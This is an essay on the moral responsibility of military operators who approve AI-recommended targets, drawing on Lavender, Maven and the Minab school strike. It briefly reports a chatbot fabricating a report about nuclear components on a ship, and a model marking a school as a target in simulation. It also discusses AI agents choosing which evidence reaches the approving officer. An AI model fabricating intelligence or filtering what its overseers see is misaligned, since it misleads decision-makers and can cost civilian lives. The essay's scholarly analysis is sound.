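# The moral agency of military personnel in algorithmic targeting

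## How algorithmic targeting works and what people do in it

Algorithmic targeting is the use of software to find, score, rank or propose people, objects or places for attack. Some of this software picks vehicles out of drone video, and some merges satellite images, phone records and informants' reports into a ranked list of targets, with a suggested weapon for each. American forces were using such a tool in Syria by 2019, the Israeli army used several in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States relied on one in the opening strikes of its war with Iran in February 2026. In all these campaigns, service members formally made the decision to attack.

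Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what service members are responsible for when software has done most of the sorting and a large organisation sets the pace. The dispute is about moral agency, the capacity to recognise moral reasons, judge by them and act on that judgement, so that others can hold one responsible. It extends beyond the officer who approves an attack to every "operator", meaning any service member whose act or omission helps determine whether forces attack a recommended target. An operator may be an analyst, approving officer, legal adviser, commander or member of a weapon crew. Operators see different information and can change different things, and much of the argument about their responsibility depends on these differences.

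### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gives a recommendation or analysis that a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, as US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines it, needs no more human input after someone has switched it on: it can pick out targets and attack them by itself. The difference has little to do with technical sophistication. A fairly simple munition that homes in on whatever its sensor is set to detect can count as autonomous, while a platform that contains a large language model counts as decision support as long as a person must approve each target.

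However, a person may have the formal right to reject a recommendation without having the time or information to use it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that a human approval step may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, sets the standard for that approval. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest statement of the rules. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept the core of these three rules as customary law that binds every state.

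Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A building counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person, or a place such as a school, is civilian when there is doubt.

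Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no ratio for comparing the two, so someone has to weigh them before the strike with the information available at the time.

The most important duty for people who work with targeting software is to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which is difficult to apply when the military creates those circumstances itself. If a command chooses to strike hundreds of sites in a day, its officers will have little time to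 check each one. That shortage of time limits what is feasible for them, even though it results from a choice by the people who set the pace.

Whether a mistaken strike violates the law, and whether it amounts to a war crime, depends heavily on the circumstances of the attack, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The relevant facts are what the attacker knew and what he or she could have checked.

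### From data to strike

Military staffs distinguish deliberate targets, usually fixed sites that they choose in advance from intelligence files, from dynamic targets, such as a moving car, that turn up during an operation. A dynamic target may leave them only minutes for the whole process. Armed forces differ in the details and skip steps under pressure, but a recommendation usually follows this path.

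Algorithmic targeting starts with a record of collected intelligence. Collection managers decide where to direct satellites, drones and signals interception, and analysts decide what to write down about the results. The analysts see the raw image or call log, and hardly anyone later in the process does. Analysts can also correct an entry, date it or note a doubt about it, but the note helps only if it stays with the entry.

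Software then compares the record with patterns that engineers and data specialists set earlier, when they chose which known fighters or sites would serve as examples and which features would count. These specialists see error rates on test samples and can retrain or withdraw a model, but they seldom see the person being scored.

Senior staff set the score above which a person or building is put forward as a possible target. They can see how many candidates each threshold yields and, if anyone has measured it, how many of those are wrong. A lower threshold lengthens the list and usually adds mistakes. The officer who later reviews a single name normally cannot change the threshold and may not know what it is.

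That reviewer gets a file with an identity or a type of site, a location, some imagery and a summary of the supporting intelligence. The reviewer can reject the candidate, pass it on or ask for fresh imagery. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, describing the time for this step as "exceedingly small". A reviewer with so little time can check that the file is complete and consistent, but would need to go back to the sources to find out whether it is true.

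A military lawyer comes next, at least for deliberate targets. The lawyer reviews the file and an estimate of civilian harm, then advises the commander on the three duties. In American practice the commander may overrule this advice, but takes a visible risk by doing so. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the American platform drafts a legal justification for each strike it proposes. A lawyer who starts from such a draft has to look for objections to a case that already looks complete.

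The commander with authority over the strike has the widest powers but sees the least raw material, receiving only a summary of the target, the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the lawyer's view. The commander can approve, refuse or postpone the strike, change the weapon or the timing, or send the file back for verification. Commanders also make decisions that do not appear in any single file, such as how many targets the staff must produce by morning and how many people will check them.

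What the weapon crew can do depends on the weapon. A pilot with live video may notice children in a courtyard and break off the attack. A ship's crew that launches a cruise missile at a distant building has a set of coordinates and can rarely check independently what is there.

Afterwards, analysts compare images from before and after the strike and report what it hit and, if they can tell, whom it killed. They can also correct the database so that the same error isn't repeated with the next target. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a human or a machine gave it. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can make the same error faster.

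### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account of operators at work on such a path comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets. Lavender, a program that marks people, gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score drew on features such as membership of a chat group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone. A separate system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. According to The Conversation's summary of the reporting, a third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.

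Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The threshold for marking someone was not fixed. Abraham's sources described pressure from above for more targets, and said that a broader definition of "operative" brought in police officers and civil defence workers. About two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists, after intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the program right about 90% of the time. A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. After the approval, officers did not have to examine thoroughly why the program had marked someone, and one source said that they treated its output as if it were a human decision.

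One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. In that time he mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a female name or voice meant an obvious mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work.

According to the six officers, the army had cut back other steps too. Superiors had settled proportionality in advance by allowing up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so the reviewing officer had nothing left to weigh. The army often skipped the damage assessment for junior targets. Hours could pass between the alert from "Where's Daddy?" and the bomb, so some strikes killed a family in a house that the target had already left. If the officers' account is correct, almost every step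 where an operator could have caught an error had been dropped or had become a formality.

The Israeli military denied most of this. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the list was not one of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army called the output advisory, while the magazine's sources called the human review a rubber stamp.

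Later reporting led some researchers to doubt the account of seconds-long review. In December 2024 the Washington Post described rules requiring an officer to sign off on each recommendation and human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction. The army had reduced the latter requirement from two pieces of intelligence to one when the war began. According to a soldier cited in the same article, some badly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because 20 seconds may well be the time that one officer spent on a final check of a file to which others had contributed, and practice probably varied between units and weeks. But the figure comes from a few anonymous officers, and because the army has published no records of review times, nobody outside it can say how typical 20 seconds was.

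People are part of the process in both versions. Goodfriend (2024) argued this in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, three weeks after the first report, and pointed to the senior commanders and technology firms behind the system. According to Abraham's own evidence, people set the threshold, approved the sample test and wrote the rule that let officers skip the check.

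### Maven, from Syria to Iran

The American counterpart began as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects in images and video. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, the software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) identified the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

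The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge who was in it with other evidence or with none. Shabibi also argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to those who advertise it as a humanitarian improvement, although a rise in deaths over the same years does not by itself show how much was due to the software and how much to heavier fighting.

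Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence feeds, ranks targets and matches them to units and weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to pick top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, ran inside the platform. Maven's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 figures cited by Livingstone. Those figures predate the version used in the war.

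The campaign began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reported that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but that rate does not directly measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and many of the files were years old, which turned out to be the problem at one of the sites.

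### The school in Minab

On that first morning, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts range from just over 150 to more than 170. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but a preliminary military investigation found in March that American forces had fired on the school by mistake while striking an adjacent Revolutionary Guard base, according to The New York Times (2026).

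The origin of the mistake is fairly well documented. The building had once been part of the base, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances cut it off, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who built the strike package never saw the note. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, worked out the coordinates from the outdated data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

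Bloomberg's September 2026 report, which relies on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, gives the fullest account of the part AI played. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes it. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, under its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. The officials called this overreliance. Laboratory experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, have tested for the same fault.

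Overreliance was one of several failures. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site before launch. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

An earlier report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, seems to point the other way. Its sources said that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Both accounts can be true. People had given the site its false label years before the war. Maven ranked the site with that label already attached, and some people who used the ranking assumed that the software had done a check nobody had asked it to do. Opinio Juris'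 *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but carried it into decisions at great speed and left fewer chances to verify it.

Software can also introduce its own errors. In another case Torpey mentions, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that generated a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components. No one has shown that this kind of error occurred at Minab.

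There is no public evidence that Maven or Claude misidentified the building from imagery, or that either one first proposed it. No one has published who reviewed the file, for how long, what the screen displayed or whether a lawyer objected. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a target in 69% to 72% of trials in a November 2026 simulation. That is a reason to worry about that model, but it is not evidence about what officers saw in February. It is also uncertain whether a slower process without Maven would have caught the error. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

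A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, which goes beyond negligence. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so anyone with a reason to check could have done so in a few minutes. The mission's findings concern the state, however, and do not establish which of the people involved in the targeting had the time, information and authority to make that check.

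In February, operators wrongly believed that the software would warn them about old data. Palantir has since added a function that sometimes does this. It re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some already. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded AI checks of its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Pentagon had not released its own findings as of 26 November 2026.

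## When an operator is morally responsible

A philosopher deciding whether to blame anyone for the Minab strike would want to know much the same things as the investigators, including who had the time, information and authority to check. Only moral agents can be morally responsible, and the usual conditions are control over what happened, knowledge of it and a real alternative. Calling someone a moral agent is not praise, as Erskine points out in *AI and the future of IR* (2024), a study of agency in international relations. The term includes war criminals but not small children.

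Almost every service member is capable of moral agency, so that capacity alone rarely determines whether an operator is responsible. Operators differ in whether they could use it when they acted.

### Control, knowledge and a real alternative

Control means that the outcome depended in a suitable way on what the person did. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

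Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be morally responsible for a wrong act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists several possible requirements: the person must be aware that the act is wrong all things considered, must believe that it has the features that make it wrong, or must only have been capable of noticing those features. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a school because the file lists it as a military base. The officer is excused under either of the first two requirements, but under the third, responsibility depends on whether the officer could have found out that it was a school.

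The capacity view fits targeting best. Officers have a legal duty to verify targets, and if ignorance always excused them, they could escape blame by not looking. The view needs a limit, though, because almost anyone could discover almost anything with unlimited time. A fair test is what the officer could have learned with the means available, given the warning signs and the duty to check.

The last condition is that the operator had a real alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion of control as the power to have done otherwise. Someone may have an option formally but not in practice. Erskine gives the example of a soldier who is ordered at gunpoint to shoot a civilian and does so. She is still a moral agent, but we might excuse her because she wasn't free to refuse.

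### Causing, answering and blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about targeting often switch between them. The crew that launched the missiles at Minab is responsible in the sense that it helped cause the deaths in the school, and a faulty valve can be responsible in the same sense. Legal liability depends on the law, which may require a state to pay compensation even if no individual was at fault.

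Answerability is the duty to explain what one did and believed. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) treats this as one ordinary meaning of responsibility, and openness to resentment, censure or praise as another. An officer can owe the victims' families a full explanation and, having given it truthfully, deserve no blame, because blame also requires a wrong act, the three conditions and no good excuse. Responsibility can also concern future conduct, such as a reviewer's duty to check the next file properly, which exists whether or not anything goes wrong.

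### The argument that the approver is not to blame

An officer who only approves recommendations might offer this defence:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if he or she had control over it and the relevant knowledge.
2. The speed and opacity of algorithmic targeting take away both.
3. So an officer who only approves is not to blame when a recommendation is wrong.

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, makes a strong case for the second premise. She includes systems such as Maven, in which a person still triggers the attack. She argues that people who work with fast computers tend to fall back on quick, routine thinking, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. They also can't see what the machine has learned. Researchers once trained a network to tell wolves from dogs, and it turned out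 to rely on the background, because the wolves in its pictures tended to stand on snow. Frequent software updates may also prevent operators from forming a stable idea of how the system behaves.

Schwarz also compares a machine's recommendation with a human commander's. An officer may know the commander's background and prejudices, and so may know when to challenge an order, but doesn't know a model in this way. Schwarz doubts that people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires.

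Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, reaches a similar conclusion about newer tools, agents built on large language models. Such an agent plans its own steps, chooses which sensors and reports to consult, and decides when to ask a person. If the agent merges the intelligence, the approving officer reasons only about what the agent selected. Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file. The omission mainly explains the wrongful charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. In such cases, she writes, final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing". She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have progressed with these agents.

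These arguments show that the second premise can be true, but not that it always is. An officer who doesn't know how a program computed its score can still check the target, for example by looking at a recent satellite image and seeing a soccer pitch. Not understanding the model matters most when the score is the only information the officer has. Officers also usually have much more time to assess a deliberate target than a dynamic one, unless someone has chosen to limit that time.

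The prosecutor's innocence also depends on her having had no reason to suspect the police. Suppose she had learned that they leave out the alibi in one case out of ten, and that she could ask for the complete file. If she then charged the man without asking, the mistake would be partly hers. An approver who knows how often a system fails, and can send a file back, is in the same position.

Most philosophers would accept some version of the first premise. But it concerns responsibility for a particular harm, and the officer also approved the attack. He may not have known that the man in the file was a baker, but he knew that he hadn't checked, and he could have withheld approval. Approving an attack while aware of one's own ignorance is choosing to risk someone else's life. The defence therefore excuses less than it seems to, even when the second premise is true.

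### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

The driver with the loose wheel is blameless partly because she had her car checked. If she had skipped inspections for years, she would not be excused just because she couldn't stop the wheel from coming off at high speed. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacks control or knowledge at the decisive moment may still be responsible because of an earlier choice that led there, provided she made that choice freely and could have foreseen that it risked this kind of harm.

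An operator might become responsible by accepting the role. Matthias writes that someone who puts a machine into operation according to the manufacturer's specification signals acceptance of responsibility for the results. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a military version, in which an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. Neither comparison fits a junior analyst well, because the army posted her to the targeting cell, she didn't choose the software, and she may never have seen its specification. She may not know what the work involves on her first day, but after two weeks of approving each name in seconds she does, and each further shift is harder to excuse if she has a practical way to object or leave.

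The tempo and the lack of checks are better candidates for tracing blame to an earlier choice, but other people made most of those choices. By Abraham's account, people approved the use of Lavender's lists despite a known error rate. They were not reviewing names at 20 seconds each, and they could foresee that the errors would cause wrongful deaths, even if they could not say whose. In algorithmic targeting, tracing often moves much of the blame from the operator who approves each target to those who decided how approval would work.

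Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. This is plausible when the records show who set which rule, but less helpful when a dozen offices each weakened a safeguard slightly and none could see the combined effect.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machines do. This would guarantee that somebody answers to the victims, but it would not make that person guilty of a harm they could neither foresee nor prevent.

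### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

If neither the approver nor anyone earlier in the process meets the conditions, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias introduced the term for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He imagined a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain it can cross, and then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led to the fall. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

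He also considered the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify the output. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He noted that if an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machines. Armed forces do have experts, but a command that bought targeting software for speed has a similar reason not to let them check every output, since checking takes time.

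Sparrow applies the problem to war, imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that the programmers are not responsible, because the machine can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose its own target, and the machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who can act outside a commander's control but cannot bear the blame. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

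Human approval avoids this problem for a time, Sparrow wrote, but a version of it returns when the human relies on a machine's account of the situation. He described a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the icon is wrong, can we still blame the pilot for firing? This is close to the position of an officer who approves targets from a ranked list. There is one important difference from the autonomous aircraft, however. Decision-support software doesn't order the attack, so a gap can't arise merely because the machine made the choice. It arises only if nobody could reasonably have known better. Showing that the approver is innocent is just the start, because one must then go through the analysts, the people who maintained the database, those who set the threshold and the commander. (The responsibility of contributors far from the strike raises problems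 of its own.)

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the risk that the human operator nearest to a complex automated system will take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but managers had ignored filter problems for weeks, and the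 designers had built a control room that misled its operators.

People worried about responsibility gaps want a named human to approve each strike, so that someone will answer for a death. But this requirement can aggravate the worry about crumple zones, which is that the named human will take the blame for other people's decisions. Sparrow recognized that holding the commanding officer responsible closes the gap but risks punishing officers for things they could not control.

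Kneer and Christen tested how ordinary people assign responsibility in a case modelled on Sparrow's. They showed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read a version with a human pilot, and the others read one with an AI pilot. In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but on average still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. The average rating for the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

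When the pilot is a machine, people apparently look for a nearby human to blame, which is how a crumple zone might form. But the general chose to send an autonomous aircraft, so the participants may have blamed the right person. The experiment measured only whom people blame, so it can't show whether the general deserved it.

### Can an institution or a machine take the blame?

Erskine offers another way to close some gaps, which is to treat certain organisations as moral agents. She argues that an organisation qualifies if it has an identity beyond that of its members, a way of reaching and reviewing decisions, the means to carry them out, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states meet these criteria, and bodies such as NATO sometimes do, but a loose coalition of countries does not. An army or a defence ministry could probably meet them too, since it can investigate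 its own conduct and change its rules.

Institutional responsibility matters where many small failures add up. At Minab, perhaps no single person knew enough to see the danger, but the institution held both the analyst's note and the targeting database and could have connected them. In Erskine's view, individuals remain responsible for their own contributions even when the institution is to blame. Institutions are also hard to punish, because they can't feel punishment and sanctions against a state fall on the people who live there.

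According to Erskine, current machines aren't moral agents because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to examine and change their aims for reasons of their own. Even a system that finds and fires on targets without help lacks it. The immediate risk is that operators will treat the software as a colleague who shares responsibility. An officer who feels only half responsible because "the system also agreed" is mistaken, since the software can't be responsible for the other half.

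### Feeling responsible and being responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of available choices affects a person's sense of responsibility. The final sample was 274 civilians, who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flight videos in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared on screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

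The researchers assigned people to four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI had greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

Afterwards, only the participants offered a single action felt less responsible. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The single-option group made better decisions than the rest, as expected when the only selectable action was the right one, but cutting the list to four or two options brought no detectable improvement. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone.

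People can feel more or less responsible than they are. In the last round, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet participants with two to six options felt more responsible for it than those with one. Some of that feeling may come from mistakes in earlier rounds, where they could choose wrongly and the single-option group could not. Even so, useless options might be enough to make an operator feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. An armed force that wanted its officers to feel in charge could add such options without giving them any more time or information.

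The reverse error matters just as much. An officer who sees one recommended target and a large "approve" button may feel like a clerk, even though rejecting the target would save a family. Nobody died in this experiment, and the volunteers were not soldiers under orders, so it doesn't show how strong either effect is in a targeting cell. But it gives a reason not to treat an officer's feeling of guilt or innocence as evidence of actual guilt or innocence. Suffering over a death one could not have prevented is still real, and it belongs to the study of moral injury.

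### Three approvers

Suppose three officers each approve an attack on a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a militant.

The first operator has 20 seconds. He can reject the name, but he can't open the sources, and nothing on the screen reveals the mistake. He is not to blame for missing it, but he is responsible for approving the name, because he could have refused and knew how little he had checked. If he approves 30 names a day and knows that about one in ten is wrong, he should expect about three of those approvals to be wrong. Lack of time explains why he missed the mistake, but not why he approved the name anyway. Pressure from his superiors lessens his blame, and the people who set the pace and removed the checks probably deserve more blame than he does.

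The second officer has an hour and the raw intelligence. She meets all three conditions, and the model's opacity gives her little excuse because she can check its conclusion against the phone records and images. If she spends the hour confirming that the form is complete, she is to blame for what she failed to learn. If she searches properly but an informant has lied convincingly, she may be blameless for the man's death, like the driver who had her car inspected. Davidovic's prosecutor example also applies here, because an AI agent may have chosen which "raw" records reach her. If so, the extra hour helps only if she can ask what the agent left out.

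The third officer's responsibility depends on why he could not refuse, or believed he could not. If the strike would have gone ahead whatever he entered, his approval made no difference to the death, and he isn't responsible for it merely because his name is on the file. If someone threatened his life, he could have refused, but others could not fairly expect him to. An order alone is a weaker excuse, and the law treats the plea of superior orders separately. Officers also sometimes believe they can't refuse because nobody in their unit ever has. If he made that mistake, he could have refused, and his responsibility depends on whether he could have known that.

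Even a powerless approver can do something wrong. If he signs a statement that he independently reviewed the target when he did not, he is responsible for the lie. He has told the commander that a check took place, and has given investigators someone to blame after the strike.

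## Acting on a probability that someone is a target

An officer who approves a name from a list rarely knows that the person is a fighter. He has evidence that makes it more or less likely, and the software may express that likelihood as a score. Whether he may act on the evidence depends on how strong it is, what kind it is, and how much more he could have found out.

### The rule of doubt and the duty to verify

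Under Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, armies could hardly ever attack anyone out of uniform. The rule does put the burden on the officer, who needs a reason to attack even when there is no evidence that the person is innocent.

Until July 2023 the US Defense Department rejected a legal presumption that people are protected from attack. Its law of war manual warned that enemy fighters might exploit one by hiding among civilians, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The revised manual told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military targets. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023)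 calls this change a mistake that could endanger both groups. The worry about hiding is reasonable, but any rule that protects civilians gives fighters a reason to look like them. The revised wording also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a flag from the software is itself information that "indicates" a military target. An officer could claim that it is.

Whether an attack is lawful also depends on what the person is doing at the time. Under treaty law, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". In interpreting this wording, the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, considers the case of a farmer by day who fights at night. If he is a civilian who fights only occasionally, a score based on last month's phone calls does not show that anyone may attack him at home tonight.

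Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide on an attack, as Quéguiner's review of the required precautions explains. A reviewer whose approval determines whether a strike goes ahead plausibly belongs to that group, however junior. How much the reviewer can feasibly verify depends on help from others, which the Pentagon has cut. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that the defense secretary gutted the military's programme for preventing civilian harm, though part of it may return. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) adds that he abolished "civilian environment teams" and removed senior military lawyers. These cuts leave an officer with fewer people to consult, and so reduce what the law can require of her.

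Governments have sometimes set a stricter standard as policy. A US presidential directive on drone strikes required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. *The Epistemology of Drone Strikes* (Blog of the APA, 2016) asks whether anyone can reach that level of certainty, and points out that knowledge, unlike belief, requires justification. An officer can firmly believe that someone is a target because the screen is red, and still have very little justification for that belief.

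### What a flag is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

About 74% of the flagged people are fighters (27,000 out of 36,700), so roughly one in four is not. A salesman could truthfully say that the software classifies 98.7% of the city's adults correctly, or that it catches 90% of fighters and clears 99% of everyone else, but none of these figures measures how often a name on the officer's list is wrong.

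The result depends on the share of people who are fighters, which statisticians call the base rate. In a city with only 3,000 fighters, the same software with the same error rates flags 2,700 of them and 9,970 other people, so only 21% of the people it flags are fighters. An officer can therefore learn little from a test in one district about what share of flagged people will be fighters in another, or in the same district after most of the fighters have left.

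The 74% is also an average. People with very high scores are probably fighters more often than that, and people who barely reached the threshold less often. An officer who sees only the word "flagged" can't tell how high the person scored. Lavender was reportedly about 90% correct in a hand-checked sample. That is the right kind of figure, because it measures accuracy among the names on the list, but it is also an average.

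### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

Suppose a unit has to review 1,000 of the flagged names. On average, 736 will be fighters and 264 will not. At 20 seconds each, the review takes 5.6 hours, less than one person's shift. At ten minutes each, it takes 167 hours, about four weeks of full-time work for one person.

A reviewer can notice in 20 seconds that a page is missing, that the photograph shows a child, or that the name and the phone number belong to different people. With ten minutes, she can also open the phone records and consider whether a pharmacist or a taxi driver would have the same contacts, check whether the phone has changed hands, and see how old the latest report is. Ten minutes is still too short to send a drone or question an informant again.

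The benefit of the extra time depends on how many errors each review catches, which an army would have to measure. If the short review catches one wrong name in ten and the long one catches half, the long review removes 106 more innocent people from the list and takes 161 more hours, or about an hour and a half for each additional person removed. At these hypothetical rates, it would be hard to call the longer review unfeasible.

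Fourteen reviewers working 12-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, and 84 could spend an hour on each. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* therefore goes too far in claiming that people cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. Trained reviewers may be scarce, though, and an hour per target may not be enough.

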